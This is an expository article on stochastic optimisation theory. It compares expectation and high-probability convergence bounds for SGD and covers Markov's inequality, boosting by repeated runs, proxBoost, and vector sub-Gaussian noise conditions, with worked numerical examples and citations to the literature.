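# High-probability and expectation bounds for stochastic optimisers: sub-Gaussian noise, martingale concentration and the single run

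## What do an expectation bound and a high-probability bound each say?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a method widely used to train machine-learning models, minimises a function by following noisy estimates of its gradient. Because of the noise, two runs from the same starting point usually end in different places, so the final error is a random variable. An expectation bound limits the average of this error over all the random draws the algorithm could meet. A high-probability bound limits the error of a single run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance.

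### The method and its noise

The objective f takes a vector x of d numbers and returns a single number, which the method tries to make as small as possible. In machine learning x holds the parameters of a model and f(x) is its average loss over data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at x, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Computing it exactly means going through the whole dataset, which is expensive when the dataset is large and impossible when data keep arriving. SGD makes do with an estimate ĝ_t, the gradient on one randomly chosen example or on a small random group of them (a minibatch). From a starting point x_1 it repeats, for T steps,

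x_{t+1} = x_t − η ĝ_t

where η > 0 is the step size. Some theorems let η shrink as t grows. Others confine x to a domain of diameter D, and then SGD moves any point that lands outside back to the nearest point inside.

The gradient noise is ξ_t = ĝ_t − ∇f(x_t). Nearly all the theory assumes that it has mean zero given everything before step t, which holds under uniform random sampling. For example, if a dataset has two examples whose gradients at the current point are 3 and −1, the gradient of the average loss is 1, and sampling one example uniformly gives noise of +2 or −2 with equal chance. Having mean zero doesn't limit the size of the noise, so a theorem also needs a noise scale σ, for instance by assuming that the average of ‖ξ_t‖² is at most σ².

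Carmon and Hinder (2024), in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, let the optimiser's output depend on T random samples and on one further random number that covers any random choices the algorithm makes. The objective f is not random. Armacki and Sayed (2025), in *High-Probability Convergence Guarantees of Decentralized SGD*, distinguish batch from streaming learning. In batch learning, samples are drawn at random from a stored dataset, so f is the training loss and the randomness is in which examples are drawn and in what order. In streaming learning, each step uses a fresh observation, and f is the average loss over the source of the data. A bound on f therefore covers performance on new data only in the streaming setting.

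Neural networks usually start from random weights, so initialisation is another source of chance. Armacki and Sayed allow any starting point, provided it is not random. Someone training a network can still apply such a theorem by treating the initial weights as fixed once they are drawn. The bound then holds for that starting point, with R as its distance to the optimum.

### Classes of objective

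Four properties of f recur throughout the subject. Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors.

- f is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.
- f is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward at least as much as a parabola: f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y.
- f is G-Lipschitz if its gradient is never longer than G.
- f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

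Even in one dimension, a function can have some of these properties without the others. The function x²/2 is 1-smooth and 1-strongly convex, but its slope grows without limit, so it is not G-Lipschitz on the whole line for any G. The function |x| is convex and 1-Lipschitz but not smooth, since its slope jumps at zero. At such a kink the theory uses a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. The first example is a common objection to theorems that assume bounded gradients. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2026) point out in *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates* that the assumption fails even for simple quadratics.

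### Which error, at which point

For convex f, the natural measure of error is the suboptimality f(x̂) − f(x*), where x̂ is the point the algorithm returns and x* is a minimiser. A non-convex f may have local minima and plateaus far above its lowest value, and a method that uses only local slopes can get stuck at any of them. Theorems for that case usually bound the squared gradient norm ‖∇f(x)‖² instead, often averaged over all the points visited. A small average means that the gradient was small at most of those points, but the loss there could still be high.

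Theorems also differ in which point they take as the returned point x̂. It may be the last iterate (the point reached at the final step), the plain average x̄ of the points visited, or the suffix average, which covers only the last half of them. For convex f, the value at x̄ is at most the average of the values along the path, so a bound on the average suboptimality also holds for x̄. This inequality can fail for non-convex f, and theorems there often concern a random iterate, picked uniformly from the path, or the best iterate. The best iterate is mostly used in analysis, since finding it would require exact evaluations at every step.

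Sadiev (2026), in *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps*, treats the output rule as part of the guarantee and warns against changing the rule without further argument. In expectation, the error of an iterate chosen uniformly at random equals the average error along the path. In a single run the two can differ. If one point in a hundred on the path is bad, a random pick has a one per cent chance of landing on it, however small the average error is.

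The choice between the suffix average and the last iterate also changes the rate. *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* (2018) covers functions that are Lipschitz and strongly convex but not smooth. With high probability, the suffix average has error of order 1/T after T steps, which is the best possible. The last iterate, which practitioners commonly keep, has error of order log(T)/T with high probability, and on some functions it does no better. All logarithms are natural, so log T is about 14 for a million steps.

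### The two guarantees as formulas

An expectation bound has the form

E[f(x̂) − f(x*)] ≤ ε(T)

In words: over all the runs that could have happened on this objective with this algorithm, the average suboptimality after T steps is at most ε(T). A high-probability bound has the form

P( f(x̂) − f(x*) ≤ ε(T, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, a run ends with suboptimality of at most ε(T, δ). The failure probability δ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller δ makes the limit ε(T, δ) larger.

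A theorem of Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *High Probability Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, shows what fills the second formula. It assumes a convex, G-Lipschitz f and sub-Gaussian noise, which is noise whose large values are at most about as rare as those of a Gaussian variable. For ordinary SGD their result becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(x̄) − f(x*) ≤ 4√3 · R · √(G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ))) / √T

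With R = G = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the limit is about 0.18 for δ = 0.01 and about 0.28 for δ = 0.000001. Making the failure probability ten thousand times smaller therefore raises the limit by only a little over half. Some dependence on δ is unavoidable. Carmon and Hinder proved that, for convex problems with stochastic gradients of norm at most G, the best achievable expected error is of order GR/√T, and the best achievable error at confidence 1 − δ is larger by a factor of order √log(1/δ) once T is well above log(1/δ).

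In the theorem of Liu and colleagues δ also enters the step size, which is

η = R / √(12 (G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ))) T)

The user has to choose δ before the first step. The probability also describes the procedure before the run. Afterwards, the error is a fixed number that is either within the bound or above it.

### Quantiles

A high-probability bound is equivalent to an upper bound on the (1 − δ)-quantile of the error, which is often the clearer way to read it. The (1 − δ)-quantile is the smallest number r such that the error is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. The median is the case δ = 0.5. Carmon and Hinder define high-probability error in this way.

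The two guarantees are related through quantiles, because the mean of a random error equals the average of its quantiles as δ runs from 0 to 1. If an algorithm with a single tuning satisfies a high-probability bound for every δ, averaging those bounds over δ bounds its expected error. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, note that statisticians often bound average loss this way. The method does not apply directly when the step size depends on δ, because the bounds for different δ then describe differently tuned runs.

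### Two algorithms with the same average

Suppose algorithm A ends with an error of 0.01 with probability 0.99 and an error of 10 with probability 0.01. Its mean error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1099. Algorithm B always ends with an error of 0.11. An expectation bound of 0.11 is true and nearly exact for both, so it doesn't help us choose between them, even though their error quantiles are quite different.

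| Failure probability δ | (1 − δ)-quantile of A's error | (1 − δ)-quantile of B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.11 |

A single run of A has an error eleven times smaller than B's with probability 0.99 and about ninety times larger with probability 0.01. Neither outcome is near A's mean. Repeating the run a few times would probably not reveal the rare large error, because three runs of A all end at 0.01 with probability 0.97, and the experimenter would then estimate the mean as 0.01.

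The table also shows a weakness of high-probability bounds. At δ = 0.01, the guarantee for A is excellent, but it places no limit on what happens in the remaining 1% of runs. A user who cares about those runs needs a smaller δ or the mean, which rare failures increase.

Real methods show the same difference between the two kinds of bound, though less starkly. Estimating an unknown mean θ from T samples Z_1, …, Z_T with variance σ² is a stochastic optimisation problem in which the objective is f(x) = E[(x − Z)²/2]. SGD with step size 1/t at step t ends exactly at the sample mean. The sample mean has expected squared error σ²/T, and no estimator has a smaller worst-case expected squared error. But Ma and colleagues recall a 2012 result of Catoni that for every δ up to about 0.37, there is a distribution with the same variance for which the squared error of the sample mean exceeds σ²/(eTδ) with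 probability at least δ, where e ≈ 2.718. At δ = 0.01, this threshold is about 37 times the expected squared error.

### Why authors want the stronger statement

The usual reason for wanting a high-probability bound is that users observe individual runs, not the average over all possible runs. Liu and colleagues argue that expectation results do not fully describe an algorithm that its user runs only a few times, which is typical in modern machine learning because each run uses so much computation and data. Harvey, Liaw and Randhawa (2019), in *Simple and optimal high-probability bounds for strongly-convex stochastic gradient descent*, call the expectation bound a weak guarantee because it allows a large variance, whereas users want confidence in the output of a single trial. Armacki and Sayed cite large language models as a case where repeated runs are often infeasible. In 2013 Friedlander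 and Goh, in *Tail Bounds for Stochastic Approximation*, were already considering practitioners who stop after a limited number of steps and want to know how far the one path they observed is from the optimal value.

The mean is still a good guide to a one-off decision if the harm is proportional to the error, and in that case there is no reason to prefer B to A. But a failed training run may waste a budget too small for a second attempt. The harm is then not proportional to the error, and the quantile is more useful.

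*Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* calls it a common misconception that training several times and keeping the best result is an efficient way to get high-probability bounds. Picking the best run requires knowing the value of f at each candidate, and f is usually an average over a great many examples. By a standard argument, estimating that value to within 1/T takes on the order of T² samples, while SGD used only T samples to produce the candidate. For T = 10,000, the estimate takes roughly a hundred million samples.

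## Why not derive the high-probability bound from the expectation bound?

An expectation bound does imply a high-probability bound, and the proof takes one line, but the result is weak when δ is small. The tool is Markov's inequality. If X is a random variable that is never negative, then for every a > 0

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

If X is never negative, E[X] is at least a · P(X ≥ a), because X is at least a when the event X ≥ a happens and at least zero otherwise. Suboptimality is never negative, so this inequality applies to it without any new assumption about the noise.

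### The price of Markov's inequality

If the mean error after T steps is at most c/√T for some constant c, Markov's inequality shows that the error is below c/(δ√T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing this bound to ε takes c²/(δ²ε²) steps, which is 1/δ² times as many as reducing the bound on the mean to ε. At δ = 0.01 that is 10,000 times as many. Under sub-Gaussian noise the high-probability bound grows only like √log(1/δ), so the multiplier is log(1/δ), or about 4.6. For strongly convex f the mean error can fall like 1/T, and Markov's inequality then multiplies the number of steps by 1/δ, or 100.

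Someone who knows only the mean can't improve on Markov's inequality. For algorithm A of the previous section, it gives a limit of 10.99 at δ = 0.01, and the true quantile for any smaller δ is 10. For algorithm B, which has almost the same mean, the same limit is a hundred times too high. The 1/δ growth in Markov's limit can also occur for SGD. Catoni's threshold for the squared error of the sample mean, σ²/(eTδ), is only a factor of e below Markov's limit, σ²/(Tδ).

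Bounded losses do not always help either. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, recalls a 2008 result of Audibert about a rule that learns from n examples by averaging over a finite set of predictors. Its mean error is of order 1/n, but its deviations are of order √(log(1/δ)/n). For n = 10,000, these are about 0.0001 and 0.01. By Markov's inequality, the larger errors occur with probability of order 1/√n at most, but a guarantee at a smaller δ has to cover them.

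The weakness also shows if we fix the accuracy ε and ask how fast the probability of missing it falls with T. Markov's inequality gives a bound on this probability that falls only like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps makes the bound only ten times smaller. Van Parys (2026), in *A stochastic subgradient method with optimal failure exponent*, proves that under sub-Gaussian noise, suitable step sizes make the probability fall exponentially in T.

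The conversion is useful when δ is a constant such as 1/2, because the bound then weakens by only a constant factor. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* that the best achievable worst-case mean is at least δ times the best achievable worst-case (1 − δ)-quantile. A lower bound on the median therefore gives a lower bound on the mean that is half as large.

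### Repeating the run

The same observation leads to an algorithm that takes less computation. If we set a to twice the mean bound, Markov's inequality shows that a run ends within a with probability at least 1/2. The chance that K independent runs all end above a is therefore at most 2^(−K). For seven runs this is 1/128, so the best of the seven ends within a with probability above 0.99. To get a failure probability of at most δ, we need log(1/δ)/log 2 runs, rounded up.

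Each run needs four times as many steps as before, because twice its mean bound must be at most ε and the bound shrinks as 1/√T. Seven runs therefore take 28 times as many steps as a single run whose mean bound is ε. The table gives this multiplier for three values of δ. It leaves out the work of finding the best run, and the last column ignores constant factors.

| δ | One longer run, by Markov's inequality | Repeated runs | One run, if the limit grows like √log(1/δ) |
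|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 28 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 80 | 13.8 |

### Finding the best run

We now have seven end points, and at least one is probably good, but we don't know which. Averaging them avoids the choice, but a single very bad point can spoil the average. Picking the point with the lowest f requires estimates of f. *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* objects to this step, as do Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2019) in *From low probability to high confidence in stochastic convex optimization*.

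The objection is more serious when SGD converges faster. Let σ₀ be the noise scale of a single function value. The average of n independent values typically misses f(x) by about σ₀/√n, so an accuracy of ε takes about σ₀²/ε² evaluations. When f is strongly convex, SGD can reach an error of order 1/T, and matching that takes the T² evaluations mentioned earlier. For general convex f, SGD reaches only order 1/√T, and order T evaluations are enough to match it.

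Attia and Koren (2024), in *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, work out the general convex case. Suppose that there are N candidates, that we average n function values at each, and that no value is off by more than σ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the lowest average has an f at most

√(8σ₀² log(2N/δ) / n)

above that of the best candidate. To prove this, one applies Hoeffding's inequality, a concentration inequality for averages of independent bounded terms, to each candidate and then a union bound over all N. Every average is then within half of this margin of the true value. The chosen candidate has an average no higher than that of the truly best one, so choosing it loses at most two half-margins.

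The constants matter in practice. With R = G = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the mean bound for well-tuned SGD is about 0.014, and twice that is 0.028. With seven candidates, σ₀ = 1, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 evaluations per candidate, the selection margin is 0.076. Reducing it to 0.028 takes about 72,000 evaluations per candidate, about seven times the length of a run. The failure probabilities of the runs and the selection add up, so the overall guarantee holds with probability about 0.98.

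Attia and Koren still obtain the 1/√T rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the runs and the evaluations share a single budget of T queries. Their method tries several step sizes, with about log₂(1/δ) runs for each, so selecting among the runs also tunes the step size.

For a large model, the main obstacle is the need for several runs. If the total budget is fixed at T steps, each of seven runs gets T/7 steps, and twice its mean bound is 2√7 ≈ 5.3 times the mean bound of one full-length run. The factor √log(1/δ) in the direct bound is about 2.1 at δ = 0.01. Where the noise is sub-Gaussian, a direct bound on one full-length run is therefore attractive, even without counting the selection step.

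### Comparing losses on the same examples

In the strongly convex case, there is a way around the T² evaluations when f is an average of losses over examples. Choosing a candidate only requires the differences between values of f, and these can be much easier to estimate than the values. Write ℓ(x, z) for the loss of the point x on the example z, so that f(x) = E[ℓ(x, z)]. Suppose that every ℓ(·, z) is G-Lipschitz and f is μ-strongly convex. Then

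E[(ℓ(x, z) − ℓ(x*, z))²] ≤ G²‖x − x*‖² ≤ (2G²/μ) (f(x) − f(x*))

If x has suboptimality g, the Lipschitz property and strong convexity at the minimiser together imply that the loss difference has variance at most 2G²g/μ, which shrinks with g. The average difference over n shared examples is then accurate to about √(2G²g/(μn)), which is smaller than g once n exceeds 2G²/(μg). Detecting a gap of order 1/T therefore takes order T examples.

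Mehta's ConfidenceBoost algorithm relies on a condition of this kind, known as a Bernstein condition. It uses half of the n examples for ⌈log(2/δ)⌉ independent runs, or six at δ = 0.01, then picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the other half. If the underlying method has mean error of order 1/n and the losses are bounded, the chosen candidate has error of order log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

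Mehta proves that the Bernstein condition holds for bounded exp-concave losses. A loss ℓ is exp-concave if exp(−αℓ) is concave in x for some α > 0, as the squared and logistic losses are on bounded domains. The objection still applies if the user sees only gradients, or function values with fresh independent noise at each point.

### The two-phase method

For non-convex objectives, where the target is a small gradient, selection is cheap. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, assume that f is L-smooth and bounded below, and that the noise has mean zero and variance at most σ². Their basic method is SGD that returns a randomly chosen iterate. Let Δ be the gap between f(x_1) and the lowest value of f. With a constant step size chosen from L, Δ, σ and T, they prove

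E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T + 2σ√(2LΔ/T)

When the noise term dominates, reaching a mean squared gradient norm of ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² steps. Using Markov's inequality to guarantee the same bound with probability at least 1 − δ raises this to σ²/(δ²ε²).

The two-phase method first makes log₂(2/δ) independent runs, rounded up, or eight at δ = 0.01. In the second phase it averages a batch of fresh stochastic gradients at each of the eight end points and returns the point whose average is shortest. Selection costs little because a squared gradient norm of ε corresponds to a gradient of length √ε. Estimating a gradient to within √ε takes order σ²/ε samples, whereas the run that produced the point took σ²/ε². With L and Δ treated as constants, the total number of stochastic gradients is of order

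log(1/δ)/ε + σ² log(1/δ)/ε² + σ² log²(1/δ)/(δε)

The first two terms come from the runs and the last one from the selection. The last term still contains 1/δ because Ghadimi and Lan assume only a variance bound, so they apply Markov's inequality to the errors of the averaged gradients. This 1/δ disappears if the noise is assumed to be sub-Gaussian.

With ε = δ = 0.01, σ = 1 and all constants dropped, applying Markov's inequality to a single run requires about 100 million stochastic gradients. The two-phase method needs about 46,000 for its runs, plus about 212,000 for the selection if we know only the variance, or about 2,100 if the noise is sub-Gaussian. For small enough ε the runs need more gradients than the selection in either case, because the number grows like 1/ε² for the runs and only like 1/ε for the selection.

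### Proximal boosting

Davis and colleagues avoid function values. They assume that f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth and that the gradient noise has bounded variance, but they assume nothing more about its tails. Their method starts from an older technique, robust distance estimation, which picks a run based on where the end points cluster.

Suppose that each run ends within distance r of the minimiser x* with probability at least 2/3. We make m independent runs, find the smallest ball around each end point that contains more than half of all the end points, and return the point whose ball is smallest. With high probability, more than half of the end points lie within r of x*. These points are within 2r of one another, so the smallest ball has radius at most 2r. That ball and the ball of radius r around x* each contain more than half of the end points, so they share an end point, and the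 returned point is within 3r of x*. The failure probability is at most exp(−m/18), so 83 runs are enough for a failure probability of δ = 0.01.

This method loses accuracy when we convert distance back into loss. If a run has suboptimality at most ε, strong convexity puts it within r = √(2ε/μ) of x*. The returned point is within 3r of x*, so smoothness bounds its suboptimality by (L/2)(3r)² = 9κε, where κ = L/μ is the condition number. For κ = 1,000, this is 9,000 times the bound ε for a typical single run.

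Their procedure, proxBoost, removes the factor κ by solving a sequence of easier problems. After finding a first point x_0 by robust distance estimation, it adds a quadratic penalty to f that pulls towards x_0, and finds the next point by applying the same technique to the new function. Each later stage recentres the penalty on the latest point and doubles its strength. At stage j the function is

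f(x) + (μ2^j/2) ‖x − x_j‖²

A stronger penalty makes the function better conditioned, and after about log₂ κ stages the condition number is at most 2. The procedure converts a distance into a loss only at that point, so the conversion introduces only a small constant factor. The penalties shift the minimiser, but each x_j is already close to the minimiser of the previous function, so the shift adds little to the loss. Each stage works to an accuracy of about ε/(2 log₂ κ) to keep the sum of these additions below ε.

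When the noise dominates, the procedure needs on the order of log(1/δ) · σ²/(με) stochastic gradients, up to powers of log κ. Reaching ε in expectation takes order σ²/(με), so asymptotically the high-probability guarantee requires only modestly more gradients. The constants are large, however. With κ = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the procedure makes 128 runs in each of 12 stages, or 1,536 in all. The first stage alone uses more gradients than the approach based on Markov's inequality, which here needs a single run 100 times as long as one that reaches ε in expectation. This is because all 128 runs work on f itself and to an accuracy finer than ε. The procedure compares better at much smaller δ. At δ = 0.000001 the number of runs per stage rises only to 294, while the single run must be a million times as long.

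Liu and colleagues criticise the method because it needs a well-conditioned, smooth and strongly convex objective and because the auxiliary problems can be impractical to solve. Davis and colleagues extend it to constraints and non-smooth regularisers, but not to objectives without strong convexity.

### From a high-probability bound back to the mean

The opposite conversion is much cheaper. Suppose that, for every δ between 0 and 1, the same algorithm has error X ≤ a + b log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting v = b log(1/δ) turns this into P(X > a + v) ≤ e^(−v/b) for every v > 0. The mean of a non-negative variable is the integral of its tail probabilities, so

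E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > u) du ≤ a + ∫₀^∞ e^(−v/b) dv = a + b

If the high-probability bound has the form a + b√log(1/δ), the same integration gives a mean of at most a + 0.89b. Converting a high-probability bound to an expectation bound therefore loses only a constant factor, whereas converting the other way with Markov's inequality loses a factor of 1/δ.

The argument needs one algorithm that satisfies the bound at every δ. The theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't supply one, because its step size depends on δ. In the earlier example with R = G = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the theorem gives a bound of 0.18 for 99% of cases when the step size is set for δ = 0.01, but no bound for the remaining 1%.

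On a domain of diameter D, part of the argument survives. The suboptimality of a G-Lipschitz function can never exceed GD there, so even a failed run adds a limited amount to the mean. If ε(T, δ) is the limit at the chosen δ, then

E[X] ≤ ε(T, δ) + δGD

In the example, with D = 2, this gives 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. We can choose δ = 1/√T before the run to keep the last term from dominating as T grows. The bound on the mean is then of order √(log T)/√T, which is worse than the best possible rate by a factor of √(log T).

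A direct proof gives a better result. The standard expectation bound, which Attia and Koren restate for convex G-Lipschitz functions, holds for any fixed step size η:

E[f(x̄) − f(x*)] ≤ R²/(2ηT) + η(G² + σ²)/2

The expectation bound needs neither a bounded domain nor a δ. In the example, the step size of Liu and colleagues for δ = 0.01 is about 0.0011, which gives a bound of 0.046 on the mean error. The best step size for the mean, about 0.0071, gives a bound of 0.014. The bound for the smaller step size is about three times as large, and it grows slowly as δ shrinks.

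The gap can become much wider. Van Parys chooses step sizes that minimise the probability of missing a fixed accuracy ε. With these step sizes, that probability falls exponentially with T, but the worst-case mean error stays on the scale of ε however long the run is.

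## What does it mean for gradient noise to be sub-Gaussian?

A direct high-probability bound needs an assumption about how often the gradient noise takes large values. Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2021), in *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that bounds on the mean error don't need such an assumption. The usual assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian. This assumption has two versions for vectors, and their constants can differ by a factor of 1,000 for the same noise.

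### What the variance leaves open

Take n independent draws of a random number with mean zero and variance σ². Their average has variance σ²/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to the square of the average, gives

P( |average| ≥ u ) ≤ σ² / (n u²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that the average is within σ/√(nδ) of zero with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶, this distance is 1,000σ/√n. If the draws are Gaussian, the average exceeds 5.3σ/√n with probability below 10⁻⁶.

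A sharper analysis that uses only the variance cannot close this gap, because the distributions in Catoni's result from the first section come within a factor of 1.65 of Chebyshev's limit. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes other estimators of the mean that need only a finite variance to achieve Gaussian-type accuracy. Plain SGD can't use them, because it adds up its noisy gradients as they come.

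### The Chernoff method

A random number X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if, for every real number λ,

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The Chernoff method turns the condition into a bound on the tail. For any λ > 0, the event X ≥ u is the same as the event exp(λX) ≥ exp(λu), and exp(λX) is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

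P(X ≥ u) ≤ exp(−λu) · E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2 − λu)

This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that makes the exponent smallest. That is λ = u/σ², and the result is

P(X ≥ u) ≤ exp(−u²/(2σ²))

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean of X². The exponential grows much faster than X², so a large value of X adds far more to the exponential's mean. For that mean to stay within the definition's bound, large values must be very rare.

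The method also handles sums. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent draws the mean of the product is the product of the means. The sum of n draws therefore has constant σ√n, and the average has constant σ/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ the average is at most

σ √(2 log(1/δ) / n)

For δ = 10⁻⁶ this gives the 5.3σ/√n above. Covering deviations in both directions replaces log(1/δ) with log(2/δ), which raises 5.3 to 5.4. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) gives this two-sided form for all sub-Gaussian distributions. The exact one-sided value for a Gaussian is 4.75, so the bound of 5.3 is only slightly larger than necessary in that case.

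Expanding both sides of the definition for small λ shows that the constant is never smaller than the standard deviation, but it can be much larger. Let X equal 1 or −1 with probability p each, and 0 otherwise. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) shows that the smallest constant for X equals the standard deviation when p is at least 1/6 and exceeds it when p is smaller. At p = 0.0005, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the smallest constant is about 0.26.

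### Two definitions for vectors

Gradient noise is a vector of d numbers, and the literature extends the definition to vectors in two ways. The norm version bounds the length of the noise:

E[ exp(‖ξ_t‖²/σ²) | past ] ≤ e

The directional version bounds the noise along every fixed vector a:

E[ exp⟨a, ξ_t⟩ | past ] ≤ exp(s²‖a‖²/2)

"Past" means everything that happened before step t. We write σ for the constant in the norm version and s for the constant in the directional version.

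The norm version implies the variance bound E‖ξ_t‖² ≤ σ² by Jensen's inequality, so it is a stronger assumption, although both use the symbol σ. By Markov's inequality, it also implies that ‖ξ_t‖ exceeds σ√(1 + log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 3.85σ. Some papers use 2 instead of e on the right-hand side, which raises σ by at most 20% but means that constants from different papers aren't directly comparable.

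The two constants can differ greatly, for example when the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in each of d coordinates. The noise along any direction is then Gaussian with standard deviation s, so the directional constant is exactly s. The squared length of the noise has mean ds², and the norm constant is about s√(d + 1) for large d. With d = 10⁶ and s = 0.001, the norm constant is about 1 and the directional constant is 0.001.

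The ratio depends on how the noise spreads over directions. All three kinds of noise in the table have mean squared length 1 in a million dimensions.

| Noise, with d = 10⁶ | Norm constant σ | Directional constant s |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 in each coordinate | 1 | 0.001 |
| +1 or −1 in one coordinate, chosen at random at each step | 1 | 0.19 |
| +1 or −1, always in the same coordinate | 1 | 1 |

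The noise in the second row has a standard deviation of 0.001 along each coordinate, the same as the Gaussian noise, but its directional constant is 190 times larger because each coordinate is usually zero and occasionally 1.

Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *A Short Note on Concentration Inequalities for Random Vectors with SubGaussian Norm*, prove the general relation. Up to numerical factors, noise with directional constant σ/√d has norm constant σ, and mean-zero noise with norm constant σ has directional constant σ. To prove the first half, they choose a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/2 of one of them. A set of 4^d vectors is enough. If the noise has length u, its inner product with at least one vector in the set is at least u/2. The Chernoff method bounds the probability of this for each vector, and a union bound over the set gives

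P(‖ξ‖ ≥ u) ≤ 4^d · exp(−u²/(8s²))

The right-hand side drops below 1 only when u exceeds about 3.3s√d, and this is where the factor √d comes from.

### Which theorems use which version

Armacki and Sayed describe the norm version as standard in almost all high-probability results for SGD. The theorem of Liu and colleagues in the first section uses it. In their proof, each step contributes two noise terms, one proportional to the squared length of the noise and one to its inner product with x* − x_t. The norm version controls the squared length directly. To control the inner product, they prove that mean-zero noise with norm constant σ has directional constant at most 2σ in any dimension.

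The lemma is convenient but can be loose. For the Gaussian noise in the table, it gives a directional constant of 2, when the true one is 0.001. The norm version also discards information about the length. It allows the length to reach 3.85 with probability up to 10⁻⁶, whereas the length of this Gaussian noise varies so little that it exceeds 1.004 with probability below 10⁻⁶. So in the bound of Liu and colleagues, log(1/δ) multiplies σ², which is ds² for Gaussian noise.

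Van Parys uses the directional version. His bound on the mean error contains G² + ds², which depends on the dimension d. But when T grows with the accuracy ε and the dimension fixed, the smallest achievable probability of an error above ε falls like exp(−ε²T/(2R²s²)), which does not involve d. Someone who knew only that σ = 1 would have to replace s = 0.001 with 2, making the exponent four million times smaller. However, the formula describes very long runs, and the dimension still affects how long a run must be before it applies.

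The directional version is worse when a proof needs the length of the noise and the user knows only that s is at most σ. Jin and colleagues warn that bounds derived this way grow at least linearly with d. Their own bound for n noise vectors with norm constant σ is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ξ_1 + … + ξ_n‖ ≤ c σ √(n log(2d/δ))

where c is a numerical constant. For d = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01 the logarithm is about 19, of which the dimension accounts for about 14. They left open whether the dependence on d can be removed entirely.

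### Which noise qualifies

Bounded noise is always sub-Gaussian. If ‖ξ_t‖ never exceeds M, then exp(‖ξ_t‖²/M²) never exceeds e, so the norm version of the condition holds with σ = M. If every stochastic gradient has length at most G, the noise has length at most 2G, so σ = 2G works.

A random variable X that lies between a and b is sub-Gaussian after centring, with constant b − a. To prove this, let X′ be an independent copy of X. By Jensen's inequality, E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] is at most E[exp(λ(X − X′))], which equals E[cosh(λ(X − X′))] because X − X′ is symmetric about zero. Comparing power series shows that cosh(v) ≤ exp(v²/2), which gives an upper bound of exp(λ²(b − a)²/2). Hoeffding's lemma halves the constant to (b − a)/2. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that no smaller constant works for all variables in the interval. A fair coin that lands on a or b needs this constant.

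Harvey and colleagues, for example, assume noise of length at most 1 and apply Hoeffding's lemma to its inner product with x_t − x*, which lies between −‖x_t − x*‖ and ‖x_t − x*‖. They remark that noise with sub-Gaussian length would also suffice, such as Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate (the first row of the table).

Averaging b independent gradients reduces the directional constant from s to s/√b, by the Chernoff argument. Armacki and Sayed explain that the norm version is harder because the squared length of the noise doesn't have mean zero and doesn't add up across gradients. A direct calculation shows only that the average still has norm constant σ. The bound of Jin and colleagues recovers the factor 1/√b but introduces a dependence on log d. Zhu and colleagues use this result for their Batched SGD, which computes a batch of gradients at a fixed point, then takes one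 step along their average.

For b independent noise vectors of length at most M, McDiarmid's inequality, a concentration inequality for functions that change little when one input changes, gives a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the length of their average is at most M(1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√b.

Madden and colleagues observe that the central limit theorem can justify the sub-Gaussian assumption for large minibatches but not for small ones. Even for large minibatches the justification is loose, because the theorem describes typical deviations and gives little information about very rare ones. If the tail of a single gradient follows a power law, so does the tail of an average of any fixed number of gradients. Such heavy-tailed noise, and intermediate classes such as sub-Weibull noise, need other methods.

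### Finite datasets

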